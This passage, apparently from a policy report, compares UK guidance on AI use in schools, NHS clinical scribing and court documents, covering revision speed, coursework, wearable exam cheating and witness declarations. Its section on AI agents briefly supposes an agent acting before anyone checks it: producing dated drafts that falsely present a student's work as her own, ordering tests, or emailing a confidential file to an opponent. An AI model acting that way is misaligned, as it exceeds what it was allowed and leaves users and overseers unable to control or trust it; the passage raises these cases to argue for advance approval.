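The coursework rule is strict because coursework measures the writer, and a grade for a clear explanation doesn't measure the student's ability if a chatbot wrote it. A judge reading a skeleton argument needs the law to be right and needs to know who is responsible for it, which the lawyer's name on the document already shows. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, took this view in its interim report. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that the Council proposed requiring no AI declaration for documents that name a responsible lawyer, but that lawyers should declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The value of a witness statement, like that of coursework, depends on whose words it contains.

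The rule for patients also has a good reason, which is privacy rather than authorship. Patients need to know about a recording so that they can refuse it, but few would mind if software improved the doctor's grammar.

The JAC's leniency is harder to judge. The written examples it asks for are evidence of what candidates have done, and it tests their reasoning at stages where it bans AI. But candidates compete for a limited number of posts, and a polished example may beat a rougher account of equally good experience. A duty to disclose AI use would be fairer to candidates who use none if everyone obeyed it, but the commission would have almost no way of catching those who did not.

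Other differences look accidental. JCQ bans students from using AI translation tools to generate assessed work, while BCS lists translation as assistive software and has no specific ban on it. IT exams don't test English, but that doesn't explain the difference, because A level art and design, the subject in the DeepL case, doesn't either. OCR's better reason in that case was that nobody could tell which ideas were the student's, a concern that would apply equally to a BCS project.

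The weak rule on labelling clinical notes also seems an oversight. A student must hand in a screenshot of a chatbot conversation, but a doctor need not tell the next doctor that software drafted a note. A GP who reads "no known allergies" might double-check if they knew that an AI scribe had written it. The software could add a one-line label automatically.

### Regulators and representative bodies in law

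The clearest conflict in the legal guidance is over personal data. The BSB lets barristers use tools that keep client data confidential and process it only on the barrister's instructions, but the Bar Council says they "should never input any personal data in response to prompts from the system". The wording is odd, since the user usually prompts the chatbot. The Bar Council probably meant that barristers should keep personal data out of their own prompts, because it goes on to suggest entering only synthetic (artificially created) data.

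Suppose a barrister is drafting a skeleton argument for a family case that names two parents and a child. The BSB's guidance would allow the barrister to use a secure tool with a suitable contract, but the Bar Council's advice, read literally, would require removing or replacing the names first. The BSB cannot discipline anyone merely for departing from the Bar Council's advice, but following that stricter advice takes only a few minutes and satisfies both bodies. The two bodies agree about free public chatbots, which the BSB considers generally unsuitable for legal work, according to Legal Cheek's *Hands off ChatGPT* (2026).

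This conflict survived even though the Bar Council commented on the BSB's guidance through the two bodies' joint technology and innovation working group. The Bar Council agreed with the Civil Justice Council that the courts need no new rules on lawyers' use of AI. The Law Society wanted more, asking for clearer SRA guidance, but the two positions are compatible because professional guidance is not a court rule.

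The SRA and the BSB differ more in coverage than in substance. The SRA does not discuss disclosure to clients in its warning notice, while the BSB requires barristers to be transparent about AI, especially if a client asks. A solicitor who lied when a client asked about AI would still break the rule against misleading clients, so the gap affects clients who don't ask. The BSB also warns barristers to treat agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, with "absolute caution" (Taddia, 2026, *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*). The SRA gives no specific warning about agents in its notice, although its supervision rules would apply to a solicitor who used one.

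### Health: a conflict that ended, and local differences

On 29 July 2026 NHS England and the MHRA settled their disagreement over whether scribes are medical devices, and NHS England no longer expects every scribe to be registered. Traces of its old position remain. *Latest news*, on the AI and Digital Regulations Service, the joint website for health organisations, still carries an October 2025 notice that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". The notice is dated, so a careful reader could tell that it is old. NHS England also still offers boards an overview from April 2025 next to the July 2026 version of its main guidance.

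The settlement also changed who is responsible for errors. The Royal College of Physicians warned that when an unregistered scribe omits something, responsibility will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts, rather than being shared under the device rules. NHS England and the MHRA agree that clinicians must review the output, so their dispute with the college is about how much the manufacturer should also do.

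Health bodies coordinated better on data. A working group that included the Information Commissioner's Office and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient data, reviewed NHS England's guidance on AI scribes before publication. GPs therefore don't have to reconcile two interpretations of data protection law.

Local NHS bodies have divided up the safety work in different ways. In Cheung, in *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care*, a set of slides, an NHS England specialist describes three approaches:

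- In North East London, the integrated care board supplies a data protection assessment and central support. Each practice completes its own DCB0160 safety documents and adds its hazards to a shared collection.
- In the South West, a regional programme assesses the risks for many practices at once. If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, a practice that has signed up need do nothing further.
- NHS England's London region commissioned a framework called NHS TEST, which assesses products in seven areas of technical and legal compliance and 12 areas of benefit.

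Two practices using the same scribe may therefore do very different amounts of paperwork. The South West approach suits small practices that cannot supply their own safety officer, but it may cause difficulty at an inspection. According to the slides, the Care Quality Commission looks for a hazard log and a named safety officer when it assesses a GP practice's use of AI. A practice relying on the regional programme would presumably need to show the inspector the programme's documents.

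The slides also include a ten-step plan for practices, which Cheung adapted from a GP federation's LinkedIn post. One step is to make sure that the supplier has Class I device registration. That was NHS England's position at the time, but a practice using the plan today could reject a legal product.

### Schools under the same rules

JCQ's rules bind all schools that offer GCSEs and A levels, but leave many decisions to the school. Schools must review how students use AI in assessments and agree how to manage it. They should allocate class time for coursework "where appropriate", so one school may have students write half the essay under supervision while another lets them write it all at home. Both can comply, but the second school's students have far more opportunity to let a chatbot rewrite their drafts.

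Schools can also respond differently to the same offence, because they deal with it themselves until the student signs the declaration of authenticity. One school might let the student start again, and another might add a detention.

Private candidates, who enter an exam through a school or college without studying there, have no regular teacher who can compare a submission with their earlier work. JCQ suggests that the school or college could supervise some of the work, look at the candidate's other work and discuss the submission with them. These are only suggestions, so a private candidate may face much closer checks at one school or college than at another.

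Ofqual told awarding organisations in April 2026 to consider whether schools with different practices, resources and understanding of the rules could apply controls consistently, but left each organisation to decide. The difference between BCS and JCQ may be partly deliberate, because BCS assesses apprentices who use AI at work. Ofqual observed that learners are more likely to misunderstand or challenge restrictions that differ greatly from normal practice in their field.

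### England and the other UK nations

Guidance also differs between the UK nations, more in some sectors than in others. Ofqual's advice applies only to England, but JCQ's rules also cover Wales and Northern Ireland, so a Welsh A level student who submits AI-rewritten coursework without declaring it breaks the same rule as an English one. WJEC, the exam board based in Wales, applied JCQ's definition to a criminology diploma student who had copied AI-generated notes into one part of the assessment. The student lost the marks for that part only, but failed the whole diploma because it requires a minimum mark on every criterion.

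Malpractice statistics are also separate. The Welsh Government directs readers to Qualifications Wales, the Welsh regulator, for its figures, so Ofqual's count of 100 AI plagiarism cases in summer 2025 covers only England. Scottish schools mostly enter students for Nationals and Highers, which Ofqual doesn't regulate and JCQ's rules for GCSEs and A levels don't cover.

The gap is larger in health. The MHRA's guidance on scribes covers England, Wales and Scotland, but it excludes products that are not medical devices and refers readers to NHS England, whose guidance is for England only. A practice in Glasgow that wants a plain summariser, which is not a medical device, is therefore referred to guidance written for another country's health service. The Scottish Government has consulted on a draft policy framework for AI across health and social care, according to Cheung.

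In Northern Ireland, EU medical device regulations apply under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there, and they sort devices into risk classes differently from the rules in Great Britain. A supplier selling a scribe that suggests diagnoses may therefore have to classify it twice, and a Belfast practice cannot rely on the MHRA's nine examples to decide whether a product is a device.

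The rules for people applying to be judges are much more alike. In Northern Ireland, NIJAC's *Applicant use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* (2026), issued in May, permits almost the same uses as the JAC's guidance, including improving the grammar, clarity and structure of a personal draft, so the rewritten application would probably be allowed in both places. The wording is so similar that one commission probably borrowed from the other, or both from the same source.

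NIJAC also bans applicants from entering confidential information about cases, clients or employers into AI tools, which matters because applicants usually illustrate their skills with real work. The JAC's ban covers only its own selection material, although lawyers applying to it already owe their clients confidentiality. NIJAC allows applicants to use AI to produce mock interview questions, which the JAC does not mention. The JAC's guidance has tougher consequences, since NIJAC warns only of disqualification from the current selection exercise. No obvious difference between the two court systems explains these variations.

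### How bodies try to align

Coordination is most effective in schools, where exam boards generally work together through JCQ (Ofqual, 2026). A school that enters students with three boards has one set of AI rules to learn. This works because the boards share a membership body and have a contract with every school. BCS drew on Ofqual, JCQ and Skills England, the government's skills agency, for its own policy, and refers learners to JCQ for further definitions of misuse.

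Legal bodies mostly refer to each other's guidance. The BSB quotes the judges' guidance, and the SRA lists documents from the BSB, the Law Society, the judiciary and the Information Commissioner. These references help readers find the other texts but do not resolve differences between them. The Civil Justice Council went further by putting judges in a working group with representatives of the Bar Council and the Law Society (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council working group on use of AI*).

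The legal regulators could also write their AI guidance together. According to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), the Legal Services Board, which oversees them, reviewed guidance from regulators, including the SRA, on when staff without their own authorisation can conduct litigation under supervision, and found it inconsistent. A joint AI document could settle the question of client data once for solicitors and barristers, who often work on the same papers.

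The devolved nations and NHS England hold regular meetings on AI guidance for primary care, which Cheung describes in slides as a UK collaboration. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum works across sectors, but its members are the regulators for competition, communications, financial services and data protection. It does not include Ofqual, the MHRA, the SRA or the BSB. The Information Commissioner's Office is the only member with a direct role in all three sectors, so the forum could help align advice on data but not on coursework or skeleton arguments.

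### One text or many?

The case for separate guidance for each sector is strongest on disclosure. Requiring everyone to declare AI use would fill court papers with declarations that judges do not need, while requiring it of nobody would undermine coursework. Separate bodies can also correct each other. NHS England's demand for device registration lasted about a year, and it might have lasted longer if the MHRA had shared responsibility for writing it. Local approaches to AI scribes could also show whether regional safety assessments work as well as those done by each practice, if somebody compared the results.

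The argument for a single shared text is that people and products move between bodies. A barrister may draft a skeleton argument and apply for judicial office in the same week, under two sets of rules on what to paste into a chatbot. A company selling an AI scribe across the UK must work out which advice applies in each nation. Small bodies also spend time writing definitions that others have already written, and lawyers can argue over each new version.

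The best answer is probably a short common text on what counts as AI, how to judge whether a tool is safe for confidential data, and what checking an output involves. Each body could then add its own rules on disclosure and penalties. The common text would not change the coursework rule, but it would remove the conflict over barristers' data and much of the difference between the two judicial appointments commissions. Finding someone to maintain it would be difficult because none of the existing groups covers schools, health and law. Without updates, it would spread the same outdated advice to all three.

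## Can guidance keep up with what AI can do?

Writers on law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. The idea dates back at least to 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn described a "cultural lag" between inventions and the institutions that have to deal with them. One of his examples was factory machinery, which injured American workers for decades before states passed laws to compensate them. A 2011 book subtitled *The Pacing Problem*, edited by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues, did much to establish the newer name. Marchant, who later helped to collect the 634 non-binding AI programmes, sees guidance and other "soft law" as a partial answer, because a body that writes guidance can rewrite it without waiting for a legislature.

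The British academic David Collingridge argued in 1980 that nobody knows enough to write good rules early in a technology's life, and that by the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology and change is expensive. Exam boards faced a mild form of this dilemma in 2023. They could publish rules on chatbots quickly and get some details wrong, or wait while students used chatbots without rules.

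### How often the documents change

The table gives the dates of three documents that their issuers have revised twice. The dates come from JCQ, NHS England and the judiciary, except the March 2026 date for the second version of the scribe guidance, which comes from *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026), an article by the law firm Ashfords.

| Document | Versions | Gaps between versions | Age in early December 2026 |
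|---|---|---|---|
| JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* | 26 April 2023, 2 February 2024, 30 April 2025 | 9 and 15 months | 19 months |
| NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes | 27 April 2025, March 2026, 29 July 2026 | 11 and 4 months | 4 months |
| The judiciary's AI guidance | December 2023, April 2025, October 2025 | 16 and 6 months | About 13 months |

The six gaps average about ten months. JCQ's first edition came out slightly before its cover date. Cambridge OCR told schools it was available on 28 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. Since then, JCQ's gaps have grown longer, while those of the other two bodies have shortened.

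JCQ's slowness is partly deliberate. Before the February 2024 revision, it surveyed schools and colleges and reported more than 1,500 responses. These led it to add real cases of misuse and examples of marking, but it still kept the changes "to a minimum". Thousands of schools have to read each revision and retrain their staff. A student who began A levels in September 2023 worked under three editions of the guidance before finishing in summer 2025.

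The table also makes JCQ look slower than it is. JCQ reissues its general rules every year, and a new edition of its coursework information for candidates applies from 1 September (JCQ, 2026). Its newest rules on AI, such as the ban on translation tools, are in annual documents of this kind, so a teacher who opens only the document with "AI" in its title will miss them.

### What happens to AI between revisions

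METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and are now up to 27 hours for public models.

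At this rate, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. It would have doubled about four times in the 15 months between JCQ's last two editions, making it 18 times as long. In the 19 months since the latest edition, it would have doubled just over five times, making it nearly 40 times as long. NHS England's last gap between revisions was four months, enough for only about one doubling.

These figures are rough. A rise from one hour to 27 is slightly less than five doublings in 20 months, so growth since JCQ's last revision was probably a little slower than the formula suggests. The formula overstates earlier gaps by more. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate JCQ's 15 months covered only about two doublings. Single measurements are also imprecise. In a January note, METR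 (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or roughly a year's growth at the current rate.

Even a precise time horizon would be little help in judging how AI affects essays. Chatbots could already write a passable A level history essay in 2023, so the growth in time horizons from one hour to 27 did not create the problem. Students gain more from a chatbot that can imitate their style or include the small mistakes a teacher expects, and METR measures neither ability.

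Time horizons are even less informative about clinical notes. A GP consultation lasts about ten minutes, so length is not the difficulty. Patients need to know how often the note is wrong, and a tool that succeeds half the time would be useless. METR's 2025 paper also reports the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, but clinical notes need much higher reliability than that. If an AI scribe makes a serious mistake in one note in 100, a GP who sees 30 patients a day will have to catch one every three or four days.

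How much AI improves also depends on the task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, models have improved most where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because developers can train them on automatic feedback. They remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

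That scoring test is the closest of METR's tasks to marking a history essay, so JCQ's ban on AI as the sole marker does not yet look out of date. But a model can be a poor judge of arguments and still write an essay that earns a good grade. In legal research, a computer can check whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports an argument takes judgement. AI tools may therefore stop inventing cases well before they stop misdescribing real ones, so the SRA's advice to check that a case supports the argument should remain useful for longer.

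### Which clauses last

The table compares the 2023, 2024 and current editions of JCQ's document to show which kinds of advice go out of date.

| Clause | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work it must be | The student's own | The student's own | The student's own |
| Examples of misuse | Six | The same six | The same six |
| Marking with AI | No rule | AI cannot be the sole marker | AI cannot be the sole marker |
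| What schools do about AI misuse | A list of things they "should" do | A similar list of things they "should" do | A similar list of things they "must" do |
| Chatbots named | Six, including Google Bard | Seven, including Google Bard | Ten, with Gemini in place of Bard |
| Detection tools named | OpenAI Classifier, GPTZero and GLTR, with Turnitin's to follow | Turnitin, Copyleaks, GPTZero and Sapling | The same four |
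| Example of an acknowledgement | ChatGPT 3.5, January 2023 | ChatGPT 3.5, January 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5, January 2025 |
| Signs of AI use | 16 | The same 16 | The same 16 |

All three editions of the JCQ guidance require students to submit their own work, teachers to refuse work that is not the student's own, and schools to report suspected misuse once the student has signed the declaration. JCQ has added to these duties and made some firmer, but has not had to withdraw any because of a change in AI.

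The product names in JCQ's guidance soon went out of date. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because it was not accurate enough, so for about six months JCQ was recommending a detection tool that no longer existed. Google renamed Bard as Gemini six days after JCQ published its 2024 edition. JCQ has changed the year in its example acknowledgement twice but still names GPT-3.5. OpenAI had replaced that model in ChatGPT by the summer of 2024, so no student could have cited it truthfully in January 2025.

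Some of the 16 signs of AI use have also become less useful, although JCQ has kept them all. One is a lack of references to events after a certain date, but many chatbots can now search the web rather than relying only on their training data. JCQ's advice to set topical tasks, which models trained on "historic data" would find harder, has the same weakness. Another sign is an essay with several conclusions, which could result from a student asking for a long essay in pieces to get round a chatbot's length limit. Signs that depend on a teacher's knowledge of the student, such as a difference between the coursework and what the student writes in class, have lasted better than signs that depend on the software's faults.

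Revising guidance can also remove good advice. The first two editions of JCQ's guidance suggested that schools consider having students sign a declaration at enrolment that they understand what AI misuse is. JCQ dropped this suggestion in 2025. A year later, Ofqual recommended a similar statement to awarding organisations, for students to complete before an assessment begins.

The scribe guidance shows a similar pattern. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that the first version told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the safety and data protection documents and ask the supplier a list of questions. The third version still contains all of this. The main correction was to the clause on which products need registration as medical devices, which failed because NHS England and the MHRA read the law differently,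 not because the technology had changed. NHS England also still mistakenly introduces version 3 as the "second iteration".

Bodies that issue guidance could put lists of products and warning signs on a separate page with a review date, where officials can correct them quickly. The duties could then stay in a document that rarely changes, and schools would not need to reread it whenever a company renames a product.

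### Where advice reached its limit

A duty can remain in force after it has become very hard to perform. JCQ's central rule, that teachers accept only the student's own work, depends on teachers being able to tell whose work it is. By 2026 Ofqual doubted that they could do so for essays written at home.

In its 2024 policy paper on AI, Ofqual said it had supported JCQ's first guidance document to get through the 2023 exams safely while it considered longer-term interventions. It noted that exam boards were receiving few reports of malpractice, but that changes in the technology made the future uncertain. Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that in July 2026 Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, planned to tell a conference that proposals for written coursework in reformed qualifications would face "far, far more scrutiny". The first of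 these qualifications are V levels, new vocational courses in England, with three subjects due to start in 2027. Designing a new course without unsupervised essays is easier than removing them from an existing one.

On 18 November 2026 Bauckham wrote to awarding organisations again. In March he had asked them to improve how they prevent and detect misuse. He now raised the possibility that no such improvement would be enough, arguing that when Ofqual can no longer have sufficient confidence that assessed work is authentic, "we must consider whether the assessment itself needs to change".

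Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and all three English A levels, and will consider other subjects and qualifications where the risk justifies it. The letter does not say whether Ofqual wants to abolish the essays, move them into the classroom or replace them. Bauckham asked awarding organisations to send ideas before any formal consultation. He also said that not all coursework is inherently vulnerable to AI.

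The proposals go beyond guidance because Ofqual's binding rules determine whether an A level contains coursework. After consulting, Ofqual would have to amend those rules, exam boards would have to rewrite their courses, and teachers would need time to prepare. Changes to a qualification normally apply only to students starting it, so those now in the first year of an A level will probably submit essays under the present arrangements in 2028. Until the change takes effect, exam boards will have to rely on the advice that Ofqual has found insufficient.

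GCSE reform shows how long a larger change can take. On 30 November, Ofqual (2026) opened a consultation on how to assess reformed GCSEs, which schools would begin teaching in September 2029. Most GCSE courses last two years, so the first exams would be in summer 2031.

### The case for keeping coursework

JCQ made the main argument for coursework when it announced its revised AI rules. It said that coursework lets students show skills that exams cannot assess, and that schools, teachers and students value it highly. A history student with several months can choose a question, find sources, compare what historians have written and revise an argument after a teacher criticises it. Nobody can do all of that in a two-hour exam. If exams replaced the essay, schools would have less reason to teach those skills, and students who write well but slowly would lose their best chance to show it.

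JCQ also argues that coursework can remain valuable with a suitable response to AI, because teachers know their students and are best placed to recognise their work. Ofqual supports part of this case, warning in its advice note that controls on AI can damage what an assessment is meant to measure.

Ofqual and JCQ largely agree on the value of the skills, but they differ more on whether a mark can still show that a student has them. If a teacher cannot tell an honest essay from a chatbot's, universities and employers can't rely on the grade, even though the honest student may have gained a great deal from writing the essay. JCQ's confidence in teachers dates from before the recent improvements in AI, and Bauckham says that teachers tell him "the same story" of having to look for uncharacteristic writing. In his Schools Week article, he also described the extra work of checking and the ethical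 difficulty of deciding when to refer a student to the exam board.

Schools could keep much of the benefit without the unsupervised writing. Students could do the research over several months, bring a page of notes into school and write the essay over a few supervised sessions. A short interview about the sources would test whether they had done the reading. This would take up classroom time and staff, and an AI tool could still have written the notes, as happened in WJEC's criminology case, but the student would at least have to understand the notes well enough to use them. According to Dyson, University College London's law faculty has similarly chosen to make more use of in-person assessment.

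### Wearable devices in exams

Moving essays into supervised rooms helps only if the rooms are secure, and JCQ has also become less confident that they are. In 2023 it wrote that exams "will be unaffected" by AI because students would not be able to use the tools. In 2024 it changed this to "should be unaffected". In 2025 it added a warning about laptops, after a GCSE student had internet access during an exam.

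The second half of Bauckham's November letter concerns wearable technology. Glasses with a camera and a tiny speaker could, in principle, read an exam question and quietly play an answer, and an invigilator at the front of the hall might not notice. Ofqual therefore requires exam boards to ensure that staff, including invigilators where appropriate, are trained in time for the summer 2027 exams to spot and deal with the misuse of these devices. Boards also had to explain before 30 November, 12 days after the letter, how they were assessing the risk, what they were doing about it, how they were supporting schools and what else they thought necessary. Those planning to act together had to describe how they would coordinate.

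Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (2026) reported that the boards had begun to respond by the deadline. The letter's demand for "all reasonable steps" repeats Condition A8, which is binding. No binding rule sets the details of the training, which could go out of date as quickly as JCQ's list of detection tools. A photograph of this year's smart glasses will help an invigilator for a year or two, until manufacturers make them look like any other pair. Bauckham recognised this when he wrote that boards could not rely on invigilators alone. Schools could instead inspect every pair of glasses at the door, which would work for any model but would take time and might embarrass students who need them.

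### AI agents

Most of the guidance describes a person who types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An AI agent given only a goal may search, write files and send messages before the user sees anything.

JCQ does not discuss agents in its rules, which describe chatbots as tools that respond to prompts and require students to keep a copy of their questions and the output. Suppose a student gives an agent the essay title, her earlier essays and access to her documents folder, and asks it to work on the coursework for six weeks. The agent could write research notes, a rough plan and several dated drafts, each slightly better than the last. To declare this honestly, she would have to hand in a record of hundreds of steps. Otherwise, the drafts would be false evidence that she had done the work herself. JCQ suggests that teachers examine the intermediate stages of a piece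 of work, and dated drafts are also an honest student's best defence against a false accusation. Both the check and the defence are weaker if an agent can produce the drafts. Talking to the student about the essay would still be a useful check, because she would have to answer for herself.

Ofqual does not mention agents in its April advice note or its November letter. But the advice note indirectly requires awarding organisations to consider agents, because it tells them to review their measures as AI tools and students' use of those tools change.

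The health guidance covers agents better, although it was not written mainly for them. NHS England lists suggesting referrals and scheduling among the things a scribe may do, and requires users to approve any output before further action. It also warns that products built on language models may acquire new functions unintentionally or through a user's instructions. A scribe that ordered tests without a clinician's review would count as a medical device under the MHRA's examples. Together, these rules make it fairly clear that a scribe may propose an action but a person must authorise it. This may be hard to follow in practice. A GP with 30 patients a day and five proposed actions for each would have 150 approvals to give, and would be tempted to give them without checking.

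Lawyers have the most explicit warning, the BSB's call for "absolute caution". Solicitors' duty to supervise work also applies, but that usually means reading a draft before it leaves the office. If an agent with access to a solicitor's email sends a confidential document to the other side, checking it afterwards will not undo the disclosure.

Guidance in all three sectors requires a person to check what AI produces before using it. An AI agent, however, may act on its output before anyone can check it. Guidance for agents would therefore need to specify which actions need approval in advance and which accounts and files an agent may open. This list could use general terms, such as "actions that are hard to undo", and would then stay current longer than a list of products.

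### Would legislation be faster?

Guidance on AI in the UK has changed faster than legislation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it has not published a bill. In the same period, JCQ revised its AI document once, the judiciary revised its guidance twice, and NHS England wrote its guidance on AI scribes and then revised it twice.

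The comparison is not quite fair to Parliament. The promised bill would have dealt with AI developers, so it would not have set rules for how a teacher should handle an essay. Parliament can also pass a law within a week of its introduction when a government insists, as it did with the Coronavirus Act 2020. The delay over AI reflects ministers' doubts about having a law at all, as well as the time lawmaking takes.

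The European Union did pass a law, but has struggled to keep to its timetable. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while negotiators were still working on the text, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not anticipated. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements for high-risk AI due to apply from August 2026. High-risk uses include marking students' work, detecting cheating in tests and helping judges to research the law. The EU has since postponed these requirements to December 2027, and the requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

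The requirements for an AI tool that marks essays will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. They were postponed partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. These standards are voluntary, but following them is the easiest way for companies to show compliance.

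## When is a binding rule needed instead?

The EU's postponements show how hard it is to write detailed law for a technology that keeps changing. Some problems may still need law, however slow, because guidance cannot reach the people who cause them. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, has considered whether lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents needs binding rules. According to the inquiry's web page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the council agreed to set up a working group on the subject in January 2025. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, chaired the group, and its members included representatives of the Bar Council and the Law Society.

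### Evidence and argument

The Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, left guidance to the professional bodies and considered only whether the courts also needed rules. Its proposals depended mainly on whether AI had generated evidence for the court to rely on. Nobody would have to declare "administrative uses" such as spelling checks, transcription and formatting. The final report followed in October.

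| Document | Proposal, February 2026 | Recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case (the formal claim or defence) and skeleton arguments | No AI declaration if the document names the responsible lawyer | The same |
| Witness statements | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content, including by rephrasing it | A witness of fact declares that AI did not generate or influence the substantive content |
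| Expert reports | The expert names the AI tools and explains their use | The expert declares AI's part in the substantive content, in enough detail for others to test it |
| Any document | Possibly a rule on asking the court's permission to use AI | No such rule |

The working group exempted lawyers' own documents because a regulated professional is already responsible for them, as the Ayinde judgment had confirmed. It also thought a useful declaration would be hard to define, because AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software and lawyers would struggle to say when they had used it. Judges would then have to spend time on the resulting questions. The group was wary of making lawyers name their tools because this might suggest that the software shared the responsibility.

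Some courts outside the UK have made binding rules on lawyers' use of AI. In the Northern District of Texas, lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page. In New South Wales, they must confirm in their submissions that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

Witness statements need more protection because court rules require them to be in the witness's own words where practicable. If a witness writes "I think the van was going quite fast" and asks a chatbot to tidy the sentence, it might return "the van was travelling at excessive speed". The witness may sign without noticing that a tentative impression has become a firm claim. An opponent can check a suspicious citation in minutes, but cannot check what the witness would have written unaided. The working group also recognised that a statement prepared with AI could mislead the court unless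 someone keeps a record of the original interview.

Experts may use AI legitimately, for example to search thousands of documents, so the group wanted them to disclose their use of it and did not propose a ban. The interim report cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in their expert witness work. It also cites an American case, *Kohls v Ellison*, in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted false information.

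### The responses

The Bar Council supported the exemption for lawyers' documents, arguing that new requirements would duplicate barristers' duties and add complexity without protecting the court any better. It saw no principled reason to make barristers disclose AI-assisted research when they do not have to disclose using established legal databases, many of which now include AI. If the court insisted on a declaration, the Bar Council preferred the New South Wales version because it only restates practitioners' existing duties.

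The Bar Council thought existing standards were not always enough. It wanted "at least some" rules, practice directions or guidance, because courts cannot assume that even lawyers understand AI. It backed the declaration for trial witness statements and argued for extending it to other statements, because AI can distort those in the same way.

The Bar Council was more doubtful about requiring experts to declare their use of AI. Some barristers feared that experts would treat a declaration as enough and not independently confirm the results. Others expected that declarations would become stock phrases of no use to the court, or that opponents would spend cross-examination time on trivial undeclared uses, such as a thesaurus. The Bar Council suggested publishing guidance first and returning to the question of rules later.

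The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers took almost the opposite view. According to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, the association supported a declaration for experts, because lawyers cannot easily judge the reliability of reports outside their own field. It opposed one for witness statements and wanted guidance instead, pointing out that a witness may rely on documents somebody else wrote with AI, and warning of "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the declaration itself.

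The Law Society wanted more regulation than either. Carey reported in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* that it asked for "straightforward and pragmatic obligations" to disclose AI use, or declare that there had been none, in prescribed circumstances. It preferred to introduce these obligations gradually, with guidance and training first.

On 30 June, the Civil Justice Council's working group reported broad agreement on lawyers' documents but different views on witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* says the group was still considering whether existing safeguards, such as statements of truth and cross-examination, were sufficient.

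In *Godwin v Godwin*, decided that April, two witnesses had put their statements through ChatGPT and said they had used it only for grammar, spelling and presentation. Neither could produce the original draft. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains that the High Court could not be sure the words were the witnesses' own, so it treated the evidence with caution. The judge therefore had a remedy without any AI rule, but the remedy was crude. If the witnesses were telling the truth, they lost credibility for using ChatGPT to tidy their writing, and a warning when they signed would have helped them more.

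In the second case, *R v FGD*, the main witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and police found practice questions with suggested answers on the witness's phone. The trial judge stopped the case. *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that decision because the jury could see the AI material and judge the witness's answers against it. The court added that courts should firmly discourage all witnesses from preparing this way, and suggested that the committee responsible for criminal procedure might consider the issue. The Civil Justice Council's recommendations cover only civil cases.

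### What the final report recommends

The Civil Justice Council's final report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The main one is that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee should draft a practice direction. The direction would gather the existing duties on accuracy and penalties for misuse into one document, and give guidance on particular uses such as preparing witness statements. Regulators would remain the starting point for controlling lawyers' use of AI.

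The working group moved the declaration on witness statements from the lawyer to the witness. It also reworded the declaration to cover whether AI "generated or influenced" the substantive content. In Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the group stresses that it is concerned with the result rather than the tool. A witness could therefore dictate a statement to AI transcription software and sign the declaration honestly.

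The word "influenced" is broad, and Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that it could cover even routine preparation and research. A company director might ask a chatbot to put 400 emails in date order, read the result and then write a statement from memory. The chatbot wrote none of the statement, but it may have left out an email that would have changed the director's recollection. The interim proposal was narrower because it listed the prohibited effects: altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the evidence. The committee could solve much of the problem by adding a similar list and a few examples to the practice direction.

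None of this binds anyone yet, but judges can act sooner in their own cases. One has already instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use, in line with the recommendation (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 9 November 2026).

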